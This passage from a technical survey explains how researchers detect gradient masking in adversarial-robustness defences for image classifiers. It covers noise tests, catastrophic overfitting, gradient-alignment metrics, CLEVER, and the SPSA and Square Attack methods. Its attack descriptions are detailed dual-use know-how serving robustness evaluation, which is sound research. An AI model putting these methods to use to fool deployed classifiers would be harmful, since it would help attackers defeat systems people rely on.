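- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail (they included versions from several papers).
- Pixel deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result.
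- Total variance minimisation rebuilds the image from a random subset of its pixels, with a penalty for abrupt changes.
- Representation-guided denoising runs the image through a neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations.
- Random resizing and padding is the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke with EOT.

None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, measured at several noise levels with ten trials per level, even though several of them include a step meant to remove noise. There was plenty of room for improvement. Averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise, an ordinary ImageNet network had 40.3% accuracy, while one trained with noise of σ up to 0.4 had 67.5%.

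The denoiser is not a case of vanishing gradients, although Ford and colleagues describe all these defences that way. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of both the denoiser and pixel deflection to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They needed BPDA for pixel deflection because it contains a step with no derivative. For the denoiser, they ran standard PGD on the whole system, which worked because its gradients were usable. The denoiser's designers had tested it only against attackers who were unaware of it. Poor accuracy in noise therefore suggests that a defence has not moved the errors away from the inputs, but the evaluator still has to find out why the original attack failed to reach them.

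Ford and colleagues argue that the designers could have found the problem themselves with a noise test. The ICML version of the paper (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) recommends test error in noise as a computationally tractable metric for defences. But they ran the test on defences that others had already broken, and no robust ImageNet model was publicly available for comparison. The ImageNet results therefore show that the test catches bad defences, but not how often it would wrongly flag a good one.

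JPEG compression can also ruin the measurement. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network, trained on noisy images, at the most severe level of a standard noise benchmark. It had 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's published images, which its makers had saved as JPEG files after adding the noise. The two sets of images look almost identical to people.

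### What adversarial training does to accuracy in noise

By comparison, adversarial training, which does work as a defence, increased the average σ at which the error rate reached 1% on CIFAR-10. It also raised accuracy on three related kinds of noise. Averaged over five levels of severity, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 81.8% for speckle noise, from 59.3% to 82.8% for shot noise and from 53.3% to 68.8% for impulse noise.

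A test that used fog or low contrast instead of Gaussian noise would have wrongly failed adversarial training, which reduced accuracy in simulated fog from 90.4% to 72.7% and on low-contrast images from 92.2% to 77.0%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine grain and low for gradual changes across an image. Both adversarial training and training on noise made networks much more robust to high-frequency changes but less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise is mostly fine grain, whereas fog and low contrast alter broad areas of the image.

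The choice of damage also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two are independent. They trained networks on part of ImageNet and divided each network's accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones. Averaged over ten kinds of damage, this score was 0.85 for an ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for four adversarially trained ones. But adversarial training had opposite effects on different kinds of damage. The score rose from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96 for Gaussian noise and fell from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78 for contrast. Their data agree with Ford and colleagues on Gaussian noise.

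### A false alarm on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues also trained an adversarially robust network on MNIST digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Ford and colleagues found that it did worse in noise than an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
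| Random smooth distortions of the digit's shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

This network looks like a failed defence by the standard of the ImageNet test. The formula predicts an error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from an image with an error rate of 21.8%. A perturbation of that size changes no pixel by more than 0.23, so the error would lie well inside the ℓ∞ ball within which the network resists attacks on most images.

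The formula goes wrong here because the network learned to threshold its input. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so if the network in effect rounds each pixel at 0.5, changing every pixel by 0.3 has almost no effect. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of pixels across the threshold. Rounding then flips about 37 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white or white to black. Small changes to all the pixels barely affect the network, but large changes to a few affect it strongly, so the boundary is far from flat.

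Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case, in which a defence is fitted to one measure of distance. That is a reasonable criticism of the network, but the claim of ℓ∞ robustness may still be true. A defence that rounds or thresholds its input can be robust within a stated ℓ∞ budget and still fail the noise check, so an evaluator who sees a poor result should try a stronger attack before rejecting the defence.

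### High accuracy in noise without robustness

A model can also pass the check without being robust. The simplest way is to train it on noise. Ford and colleagues found that this increased both the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. It had more effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how wide the gap can be. It compares 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. The table gives its results for four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel by up to 0.08. The noise score counts only images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean.

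| Training | Clean accuracy | Score in noise | Accuracy after 20 steps of PGD | Accuracy after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 76.19% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 90.92% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| On the worst of several noisy copies (CVaR) | 89.91% | 87.75% | 33.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 97.89% | 49.46% | 46.34% |

Training on noise more than halved the network's errors on noisy inputs, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. Adversarial training improved accuracy both in noise and under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets and concluded that adversarial training generally improves accuracy in noise, but training on noise doesn't generally improve adversarial robustness. A defence that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect, but an improvement doesn't show that the defence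 is robust.

The CVaR network is the most difficult case for the noise check. It appears partly robust, with 33.45% accuracy under PGD, and its noise score is well above the ordinary network's. But an attack with a different loss, also run for 20 steps, reduced its accuracy to 0%. As with the ballot classifiers, the gradient of the usual loss was a poor guide to adversarial examples that an attack using a better loss could find. An evaluator who relied on PGD and Gaussian noise would probably have accepted the network as robust.

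The result also depends on which images are counted. Multiplying clean accuracy by the noise score gives a rough figure for accuracy on all noisy images. For noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, this is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, because the latter makes more mistakes on clean images. At 0.12 the order reverses, to about 45% and 80%. Accuracy on all images under mild noise would therefore wrongly suggest a problem with adversarial training. An evaluator can avoid this by using noise strong enough to sharply reduce the ordinary network's accuracy, or by counting only images that each model classifies correctly when clean.

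Researchers disagree about how much training on noise improves adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues found that even large noise during training did not significantly reduce their networks' vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task for which they could approximate unlimited training data, and found that training on Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true border between classes, where mistakes are easier to excuse. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The measure of robustness may also contribute, because accuracy under perturbations up to a fixed size stays at zero if training moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs but not beyond that size.

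There is also a theoretical reason to expect robustness to random perturbations to differ from robustness to worst-case ones. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses linear regression with Gaussian inputs. In that setting, the loss in ordinary performance from withstanding all but a small share of random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the loss from withstanding the worst perturbation does not.

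Even among robust models, higher accuracy under random noise does not always mean higher accuracy under attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to extreme adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method achieved better accuracy than standard adversarial training under random perturbation but slightly lower accuracy under PGD. Gaussian noise can help show whether a defence has moved errors away from the clean inputs or left them in place, but it is a poor way to rank two defences that have both moved them.

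## Comparing gradients before and after a small random step: single-step adversarial training

The tests so far use noise to look for errors, but noise can also show whether the gradient at an image is a good guide to the rest of its ε-ball. An evaluator computes the gradient, moves the image a small random distance and computes the gradient again. If the two gradients point in very different directions, an attack that relied on the first may have failed for that reason.

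Much of the evidence comes from adversarial training with FGSM, which computes one gradient per training example, whereas PGD computes one per step. This saves a lot of time, but it sometimes causes unintended gradient masking, leaving a network that resists FGSM and almost no other attack.

### How training can bend the loss

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an Inception v3 network for ImageNet, adversarially trained with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. On an ordinary Inception v3, one such step produced 19% as much loss as an iterative attack, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained network.

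The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so it had not vanished. The problem was its direction, measured by the cosine similarity between the perturbations of the single-step and multi-step attacks. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature very close to the images.

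Tramèr and colleagues therefore put a random step before the gradient step:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ is smaller than ε. They called this R+FGSM. The table gives error rates for the least-likely-class version, with a budget of 16/256 and half of it spent on the random step.

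| Attack | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, starting with a random step worked better than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than choosing each pixel's direction at random. Some increase in error is normal, since the random step also raised the error on the ordinary network by about ten percentage points, but the adversarially trained network's increase from 26.6% to 64.8% was abnormally large.

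### A one-dimensional example

A made-up loss with a single variable shows why the random step helps. Let $v$ be the change to the input, anywhere between −ε and ε, and let

$$L(v)=v\left(1-3e^{-v^2/s^2}\right),$$

with $s$ much smaller than ε. (This loss can be negative, but adding a constant would fix that without changing the slope.) Away from zero the exponential is negligible, so $L(v)\approx v$ and the loss is highest at $v=\varepsilon$. The slope is

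$$L'(v)=1-3e^{-v^2/s^2}\left(1-\frac{2v^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The slope of the loss is −2 at the clean input, $v=0$, and positive wherever $|v|$ exceeds about $0.53s$. The loss therefore rises across almost the whole ball and falls only in a narrow strip around the clean input.

FGSM computes a slope of −2 at zero and steps to $v=-\varepsilon$, where the loss is the lowest in the ball. An attack that starts at a random point gets a positive slope unless it starts inside the strip, which contains only 2.6% of starting points when $s$ is a twentieth of $\varepsilon$. PGD also needs a random start. If it starts from the clean input with a step size $\alpha$ larger than $0.53s$, the first step takes it to $-\alpha$, where the slope is positive, and the second takes it back to zero. It then keeps alternating between the two points.

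The benefit of a random step depends on how the strip extends across an image's pixel values. Suppose the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is the sum of 3,072 copies of $L$, one for each pixel value. Uniform noise moves about 97% of the values out of their strips, and the next gradient has the right sign for all of those values.

Suppose instead that the loss is a single copy of $L$, with $v$ measuring how far the image has moved towards one corner of the box. Uniform noise typically moves the image by only a fraction $1/\sqrt{3n}$ of the distance to that corner, about 1%, while the strip extends to 2.6%, so about 99% of random starts stay inside the strip. The gradient would then look stable under noise but still point the wrong way.

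### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM, limiting perturbations to 8/255, and attacked them using 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. Accuracy under this attack was 0% when the FGSM steps started at the clean images and 44.01% when they started at uniformly random points within the limit. Increasing the step size to 10/255 with random starts raised accuracy to 46.06%, but increasing it to 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0%. Training with seven steps of PGD gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

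Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed this collapse when they trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ε-ball fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A random step therefore reveals the bend in this network, as it did in the example with one strip per pixel.

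Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its outputs go through units that replace negative values with zero. On a clean image most outputs were negative, so most of those units were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. When they set this filter to zero, the similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

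The most detailed record is in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which uses checkpoints of an FGSM-trained network saved every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's perturbation and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Finer measurements showed this similarity starting to decline 200 to 300 batches before accuracy collapsed, so it can give a short warning.

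Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes as the network loses robustness, so minimising it does little to reverse the drift. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead proposes that the network overfits to the training perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a model give a particular output.

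Weak multi-step attacks can miss the collapse. Pan's collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255. In one run of another training method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images even though robustness on the test images had collapsed.

### Why a random start only postpones the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they expose the network to more varied perturbations. FGSM from a clean image changes every pixel by exactly ε, whereas a random start also produces smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving each perturbation to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, where FGSM's perturbations always lie. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety in size was unnecessary.

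They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a step of size $\alpha$ from a uniformly random start, followed by clipping to the box, the root-mean-square length is

$$\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

With the recommended step size $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, the perturbation has a length of about $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt n$, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ for plain FGSM. The gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. If the shorter perturbation is the whole benefit of random starts, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do about as well. It did: training at 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 45.60% for random starts. Random starts raised the largest workable training budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

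*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of random starts to recovery instead. An attack with a random start can still find a useful direction after the collapse begins, which lets training restore robustness. As evidence, the paper describes a network trained using FGSM without random starts, with a switch to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. The network collapsed several times but ended up robust.

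On either account, random starts protect only temporarily. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that random-start training often still produced networks with masked gradients and no robustness to gradient-free attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw the problem in training with two-step PGD at larger perturbation budgets.

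An evaluator should not test a network only with the random-start attack used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on R+FGSM examples until it got more than 90% of them right. Twenty steps of PGD then reduced its accuracy to 18.0%.

### Measures of gradient stability

Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their similarity measure gradient alignment. With $\eta$ drawn uniformly from the ε-ball around zero, it is

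$$\mathbb E_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

The alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball. For the example with one strip per pixel and $s=\varepsilon/20$, it is about −0.9. Measuring it requires only two gradients per image and no attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also added a penalty on low alignment to training, which prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 budget they tried, up to 32/255. The penalty made training about three times slower. High alignment is weaker evidence for a network trained to have it, so evaluating such a network requires another test.

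Another approach is to measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the largest departure in the ball,

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\Big|.$$

In the one-dimensional example, the slope at the clean input predicts a loss of −2ε at $v=\varepsilon$, where the actual loss is +ε, so the departure there is 3ε. The measure leads directly to a limit on the damage an attack can do:

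$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

If all three terms on the right are small, the loss is low everywhere in the ball. But finding γ, the largest departure, is a search problem much like finding an adversarial example, and a gradient-based search can fail for the same reasons. Random sampling gives only a lower bound on γ.

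Poor local linearity can also occur without the collapse. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent the collapse but was not necessary. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline gradually during FGSM training at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 without any collapse, much as it does in PGD training. Evaluators should therefore try a stronger attack before rejecting a defence because of a low value.

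### The five metrics of Gomes

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, wanted a number for the degree of gradient masking, instead of a checklist that a defence passes or fails. He computed five candidates for 25 CIFAR-10 models:

- The gradient norm is the average length of the gradient.
- FGSM–PGD cosine similarity compares the perturbations that the two attacks produce.
- Robustness information compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a nearby boundary point, which he found with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. (Both are gradients of the difference between two class scores.)
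- Linearisation error is the relative error in predicting a class score from its gradient at the image.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at consecutive PGD steps.

One of his models was trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. At a test budget of 8/255, it had 77% accuracy under FGSM, 0% under PGD and 1% under the gradient-free SPSA attack. Its accuracy on clean images was only 71%, so FGSM made the images easier to classify. This matches the one-dimensional example, in which FGSM moves the input to the point of lowest loss. The table compares this model with two others, using a budget of 8/255 for the metrics that need one.

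| Metric | FGSM training at 16/255 | PGD training at 8/255 | Undefended ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.742 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine similarity | 0.066 | 0.719 | 0.064 |
| Robustness information | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.336 |
| Linearisation error | 11.28 | 0.43 | 3.85 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.078 | 0.586 | 0.038 |

To judge the metrics, Gomes correlated them with the difference between a model's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. FGSM–PGD cosine similarity and PGD collinearity had the strongest correlations. Gradient norm and linearisation error at 8/255 also correlated well, and robustness information had the weakest correlation. The comparison somewhat favours the top two metrics, because a metric that compares FGSM with PGD will track the difference between their results.

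The undefended network scores as badly as the masked one on both of the best metrics. Its accuracy was 43% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so a single gradient was a poor guide there too. The network is clearly not robust, but an evaluator cannot distinguish it from a failed defence by these scores alone. Gomes adds that normal values differ between architectures, so an evaluator first needs a robust model of the same architecture for comparison.

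His choice of benchmark may also make robustness information look less useful than it is. PGD itself overstated the robustness of three of his models by more than ten percentage points. These were the defences Adversarial Interpolation (73.5% accuracy under PGD, 39.0% under AutoAttack) and Feature Scatter, and a network trained with clipped gradients. They had the lowest robustness information of all 25 models, between 0.135 and 0.208, and the next lowest value was 0.336. Three cases could be a coincidence, but they are the ones in which an evaluator who relies on PGD would be misled.

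### Comparing the gradient with the loss itself

All of these measures can be misleading if the software computes the wrong gradient. An evaluator can look for this with a finite-difference check, the comparison of predicted and measured slopes described earlier. In the one-dimensional example, the measured slope is

$$\frac{L(\eta)-L(-\eta)}{2\eta}=1-3e^{-\eta^2/s^2}.$$

With $\eta=s/10$ the measured slope is −1.97, close to the true slope of −2, so the gradient passes the check even though it sends FGSM in exactly the wrong direction. With $\eta=2s$ the measured slope is +0.95, which makes the bend obvious. A larger step is needed to test whether a correct gradient is also useful for an attack.

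*DRIFT* relied on small steps for its check, and even over those steps the mismatch was about as large as a typical slope. The defence trains four small filters so that their gradients point in different directions, then puts one of them, chosen at random for each run, in front of a classifier. The largest step in the check had a length of 0.01. For a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, a corner of the ε-ball at the defence's budget of 4/255 is about 6.1 away, so the check covered less than 0.2% of the distance an attack can travel. *DRIFT* also presents a smooth plot of the loss along two random directions as evidence against masking, but the plot extends only about 0.012 from the image in each direction.

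The median mismatch was 0.0056, 0.0077 and 0.0048 for steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, respectively. If the gradient were exact and the loss smooth, the mismatch would come from curvature and shrink about a hundredfold with each tenfold reduction in the step, until rounding errors took over. The mismatch hardly changed, so the gradient was probably inaccurate.

A likely reason is that the check used BPDA and treated each filter as if it left the image unchanged, although the filters have proper derivatives. The defence's own attack results support this explanation. On a vision transformer, PGD left 64.17% accuracy with this approximation and 56.74% with the filters' actual gradients.

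Another weakness in the evaluation was that the attacks averaged the gradient over only five random draws of the filters. No finite-difference check would have revealed this, but with 20 draws, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 57.6% to 38.6%.

### A staircase that defeats gradients at random points

If one gradient is unreliable, it seems natural to compute thousands at random points. CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), does this in order to estimate how far the nearest adversarial example is without running an attack. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the right class over another class, and let $K$ be the greatest length of its gradient within a distance $R$ of the image $x_0$. The lead cannot fall faster than $K$ per unit of distance, so there is no error of that kind closer than

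$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{K},\,R\right).$$

Nobody can compute $K$ exactly for a large network, so CLEVER samples gradients in the region and estimates their maximum length with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample. Put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, so that every pixel value $x$ becomes

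$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c},$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up to a whole number. With $c=255$ this only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which most image files have anyway. The network's accuracy and its adversarial examples are essentially unchanged. But a staircase is flat except at the jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of $K$ is zero and the score takes its maximum value, $R$.

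CLEVER requires a function whose slope is limited, and a staircase function's slope is not. Goodfellow addressed this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which meets the requirement however narrow it is. But the ramps have to be extremely narrow to avoid being sampled. A typical CLEVER run on ImageNet uses 200 batches of 1,024 samples. If an image has 3,072 pixel values, at least one value in the run will probably land on a ramp unless the ramps take up less than about two billionths of each stair. The gradient on a ramp is enormous, so a single hit would reduce the highest possible score to nearly zero.

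32-bit numbers cannot represent ramps this narrow, but rounding can flatten a function even without a staircase. Goodfellow gives the example of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs until the computed gradient is exactly zero. CLEVER does not flag this, so a user cannot tell from a high score whether the model is robust.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool, so a user who knows about the staircase can apply BPDA and treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tried this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with the colour depth reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation falsely raised the score. They also noted that CLEVER uses the raw class scores,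 which avoids the softmax rounding that affected the ballot classifiers, and that random sampling is likely to avoid masking confined to a small region around the image.

Their reply deals with staircases the user knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for those, and his objection to silent failures still applies. CLEVER remains in use as a reference method, and the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* includes it among the ways to estimate $K$.

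Gradient alignment also fails to detect obfuscated gradients when the loss is piecewise constant. The gradient is zero on each flat region, so it stays zero when a random step moves the input from one region to another. The cosine similarity between two zero vectors is undefined. The model's scores still differ between regions, so an attack that uses only scores can still increase the loss.

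## Random search guided by the model's scores: SPSA and Square Attack

An attacker who uses only the model's scores can run a random search, which changes the input at random and keeps the change if it raises the loss. Each attempt therefore starts from the best result so far. Blind sampling of the ε-ball uses the model's output only to check for an error, so later draws are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

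The linear model with $n$ weights of size $m$, in which an FGSM step shifts the score by $\varepsilon mn$, shows how much this helps. The best of 5,000 random corners of the ε-ball shifts it by about 3.7 standard deviations, or $3.7\,\varepsilon m\sqrt n$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 7% of the FGSM shift. Suppose the attacker instead starts at one random corner, flips the change to a randomly chosen pixel value between +ε and −ε, and keeps the flip if the loss rises. Each value stays right once the attacker has tried it, and after $N$ queries the share of values tried is

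$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^N\approx 1-e^{-N/n}.$$

With 5,000 queries this is 80%. The untried values cancel on average, so the shift is also about 80% of what FGSM achieves, without using a gradient. In a neural network the best change to one pixel depends on the others, so the search may have to revisit pixels, but it still accumulates progress.

### SPSA: a gradient estimate from pairs of points

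Uesato and colleagues turned SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992, into an attack on defences that might hide adversarial examples. Let $f(x)$ be the raw score of the right class minus the highest other score, so that the model is wrong when $f$ is negative. The attack draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1 and evaluates the model at two points on opposite sides of the current image. Its gradient estimate is

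$$g=\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v,$$

where δ sets the distance. The attack averages $g$ over many draws of $v$, takes a step that should lower $f$, and projects the result back into the ε-ball.

A single pair of evaluations gives a rough estimate for every pixel at once. If $f$ is linear with weights $w$, entry $i$ of the estimate is

$$g_i=w_i+v_i\sum_{j\neq i}w_jv_j.$$

The sum has mean zero, so the average approaches the true gradient as the number of draws grows. For equal weights of size $m$, averaging over $N$ draws leaves an error with a standard deviation of about $m\sqrt{n/N}$. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 draws per step, which for a CIFAR-10 image would give the right sign for about 95% of the pixel values. With 256 draws, about 61% would have the right sign.

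SPSA takes a lot of computation. Each draw requires two evaluations of the model, so a full run of 100 steps with 8,192 draws per step takes about 1.6 million evaluations per image, though many of the reported attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. With fewer draws per step, SPSA can fail even on a model with no defence. On an undefended ImageNet network, it left 29% accuracy with 256 draws per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

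SPSA can succeed where the gradient is misleading because it measures the change in loss over a finite distance. On Goodfellow's staircase, SPSA's two evaluations give different scores if δ spans several stairs. In the one-dimensional example with a separate strip for each pixel value, the average SPSA estimate equals the finite-difference slope and has the right sign once δ exceeds about $1.05s$.

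Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier that first compressed each image as a JPEG. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 15% against examples transferred from the undefended network and 0% against SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against transferred FGSM examples and about 10% against SPSA. PixelDefend ran so slowly that they could test it on only 100 images, but the SPSA result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA.

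### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with the gradient estimate and searched directly for changes that lower $f$. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. It divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, resets the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε at random.
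3. It evaluates the model once. If $f$ has fallen, it keeps the new image, and otherwise it goes back to the previous one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

Square Attack usually has a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, and the attack halves this share eight times on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size. On a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. The ℓ2 version moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another, keeping the perturbation's ℓ2 norm at ε.

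Squares suit image networks because each filter in a convolutional layer covers a small square patch. Among all shapes with a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete patches. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel. Both versions eventually fooled the network on every image.

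On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the median successful attack took one query, so random stripes alone caused errors on about half of the images. An evaluator who samples without using the model's scores would probably find more errors with stripes than with independent noise in each pixel.

### Where it beat gradient attacks

The most striking result comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who attacked under the ℓ2 distance the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack. SignHunter is another attack that uses only the model's scores.

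| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 starts would have suggested that the network was robust on more than a third of the images, but a single run of Square Attack broke almost all of them. The network's poor accuracy in Gaussian noise was misleading about its ℓ∞ robustness, but it did reflect a real weakness under ℓ2, where an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels.

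SignHunter failed because it changes every pixel by the same amount. An ℓ2 limit of 2.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels allows only 0.09 per pixel, and this network withstands changes of up to 0.3. An attack that doesn't use gradients can therefore still miss the adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

Square Attack also did well against clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the raw scores of different images, and logit squeezing, which penalises the size of those scores. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, one run of PGD left clean logit pairing with 62.4% accuracy and logit squeezing with 70.6%. Other researchers had broken these defences with up to 10,000 restarts of PGD, which left 4.1% and 5.0% respectively. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 6.1% and 2.6%.

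### AutoAttack and the rule for comparing attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes Square Attack in AutoAttack, with one run of 5,000 queries. AutoAttack also contains APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, and FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time, and AutoAttack tries nine classes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

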